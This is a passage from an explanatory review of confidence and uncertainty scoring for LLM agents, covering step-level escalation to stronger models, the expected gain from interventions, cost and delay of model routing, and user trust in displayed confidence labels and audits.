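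Lin and colleagues tested four models as agents on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all the steps also hid overconfidence late in the trajectories. They argue that a single score at the end comes too late, since the agent may already have made a mistake it can't undo.

Methods for scoring single answers can still be adapted to trajectories, with uneven results. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested five models on customer service and other tool-use tasks. Agreement among repeated trajectories was often the best predictor of success, and the model's own judgment of the trajectory was usually the best of the methods that needed less computation. Scores from token probabilities depended heavily on how the steps were combined. For one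 model on telephone support tasks, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.23 when it came from the first step and 0.73 when averaged over all steps. Repeating a trajectory also means carrying out the task again, which is easy in a simulation but not when the task involves issuing real refunds.

A system can act on the score at each step of a task. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over the step if the small model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The developer sets the threshold by deciding how many calls to the larger model to allow per task. Piatrashyn and colleagues found that the token probabilities of the proposed action indicated mistakes better (AUROC of about 0.70) than those of the reasoning before it (0.60 to 0.68).

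In a simulated household, Qwen3-80B completed 68% of tasks alone and GPT-5.2 completed 78%. Handing Qwen's uncertain steps to GPT-5.2 gave 81%. Overall, handing over about 15% of decisions was enough to match the large model. Handing over random steps with the same call budget gave 77%, so most of the improvement came from using the stronger model for some steps. Choosing those steps by uncertainty score added 4 percentage points.

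### When intervening helps an agent

A high risk of failure is not enough to justify an intervention. Let f be the chance that the agent will fail if left alone, s the chance that an intervention would rescue a failing task, and h the chance that it would ruin a successful one. The expected gain in the success rate is

f × s − (1 − f) × h

Suppose a model would fail 60% of tasks without intervention, and intervening fixes 20% of those failures but spoils 10% of the tasks that would have succeeded. Intervening then raises the success rate by 8 percentage points. If most of the failures can't be fixed, and intervening fixes only 5% of them, it lowers the success rate by 1 point. An uncertainty score may give a good estimate of the failure rate but contain little information about how often intervening would fix or spoil an answer.

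Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured these effects directly. They took 1,864 trajectories from two agents and tried four interventions at every step except the last: asking the agent to reflect, adding a critic's feedback, having a stronger model choose the next action, and giving advice based on past failures. They let the agent finish the task after each intervention, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

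Uncertainty predicted fairly well which tasks would fail, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 on the main test, but it was a poor guide to where an intervention would help. The scorers that best detected failing tasks were not the best at finding where to intervene, and even the best scorer's ranking of steps had a typical correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of one kind of intervention. Intervening at a random step of a successful task lowered the average score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other.

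Li and colleagues then trained a monitor on the measured benefits and limited how often it could disturb successful tasks. It improved results in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. The gains ranged from about 1 point for one agent on tasks with simulated phone apps to 26 points for the same agent on household tasks. Training the monitor requires running many tasks repeatedly to measure each intervention's effect, which is possible only in an environment that can be reset.

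Confidence scores can help decide which of an agent's steps to review when only a few can be checked. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) estimates the confidence of a closed agent by using another model to compute the probabilities of its tool calls. The experimenters inserted an error into each trajectory and allowed one check. Checking the least confident call repaired the error 92% of the time on one test and 65% on another, compared with 42% and 40% for a random call. Showing the agent the score after each tool call also raised the share of phone-app tasks it completed from 59.5% to 73.1%. With the score, the agent completed 100 tasks that it had failed without it, but failed 43 that it had completed.

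### Delay, cost and a measured deployment

Most of these results come from saved datasets or simulated tasks, but Guo and colleagues report an eight-week pilot of RouteNLP in a company's customer service division, with about 5,000 queries a day. A small classifier first chooses one of four models, the most expensive of which costs about 800 times as much as the cheapest. The chosen model generates an answer, and the system averages 1 − p over the answer's tokens, where p is each token's probability. If the average is too high, the system escalates the query to the next model. It also uses escalated queries as training examples for the cheaper models.

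The pilot cut the cost of running the models by 58%, and 91% of responses were accepted. The acceptance rate does not measure accuracy, because a fluent wrong answer may also be accepted. The paper's summary reports that delay for the slowest 1% of requests fell from 1.8 seconds to 0.4, but these figures are less useful because they appear elsewhere in the paper as the output of a simulation.

Confidence scores account for only part of the result. In a separate benchmark, the full system reached 97.1% of the largest model's quality at 15.9% of its cost, compared with 95.2% of the quality at 13.4% of the cost without the confidence check. The check added about two points of quality at a small extra cost, and most of the saving came from choosing and training cheaper models.

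Trying a cheap model first saves money only if the cheap model succeeds often enough, because each escalated query incurs the cost of both models. If the cheap model costs $0.80 for a batch of queries and the expensive one costs $8, the combined cost in dollars is 0.80 + 8e, where e is the share of queries escalated. This is less than $8 when e is below 90%. Escalation also adds delay, because the second model can't start until the first has finished and the score is ready. Human review may take minutes or hours, which is acceptable for an insurance claim but not for a live conversation.

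### Displayed scores and false reassurance

A system can also release the answer with its score and leave the decision to the user. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested how people respond to such scores in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some also saw a confidence indicator, such as a high or low label or a figure of 85% or 30%, while others saw sources or nothing extra.

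The indicators had little effect on how accurate people thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by almost exactly the same amount. Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a measurable effect on trust, but the answer's correctness had a very large one. Trust fell most after a wrong answer marked as high-confidence.

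The experiment may understate the effect of indicators in ordinary use. Participants saw one static example and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to focus on the label. They also had no chance to learn, as a regular user might, whether the labels were reliable.

In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what a confidence score means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched its source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. This misreading is dangerous because a confidence score involves no such check. A label such as "not checked against a source" might prevent it, although the study did not test that wording.

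A threshold can give reviewers and managers the same false comfort. *Pinocchio* (2026) sorts benchmark answers to financial questions into three tiers by confidence. In its "green" tier, 27 of the 571 answers (4.7%) were wrong. If nobody checks that tier, those errors will go unnoticed until they cause trouble.

A random audit of released answers can find errors. If 4.7% of the answers are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one error. Estimating the error rate to within about two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes around 450 answers, and estimating it to within one point takes about 1,700. The auditors should probably grade the answers without seeing the scores, since a high-confidence label made people in Warren and colleagues' experiment rate both correct and wrong answers as more accurate.
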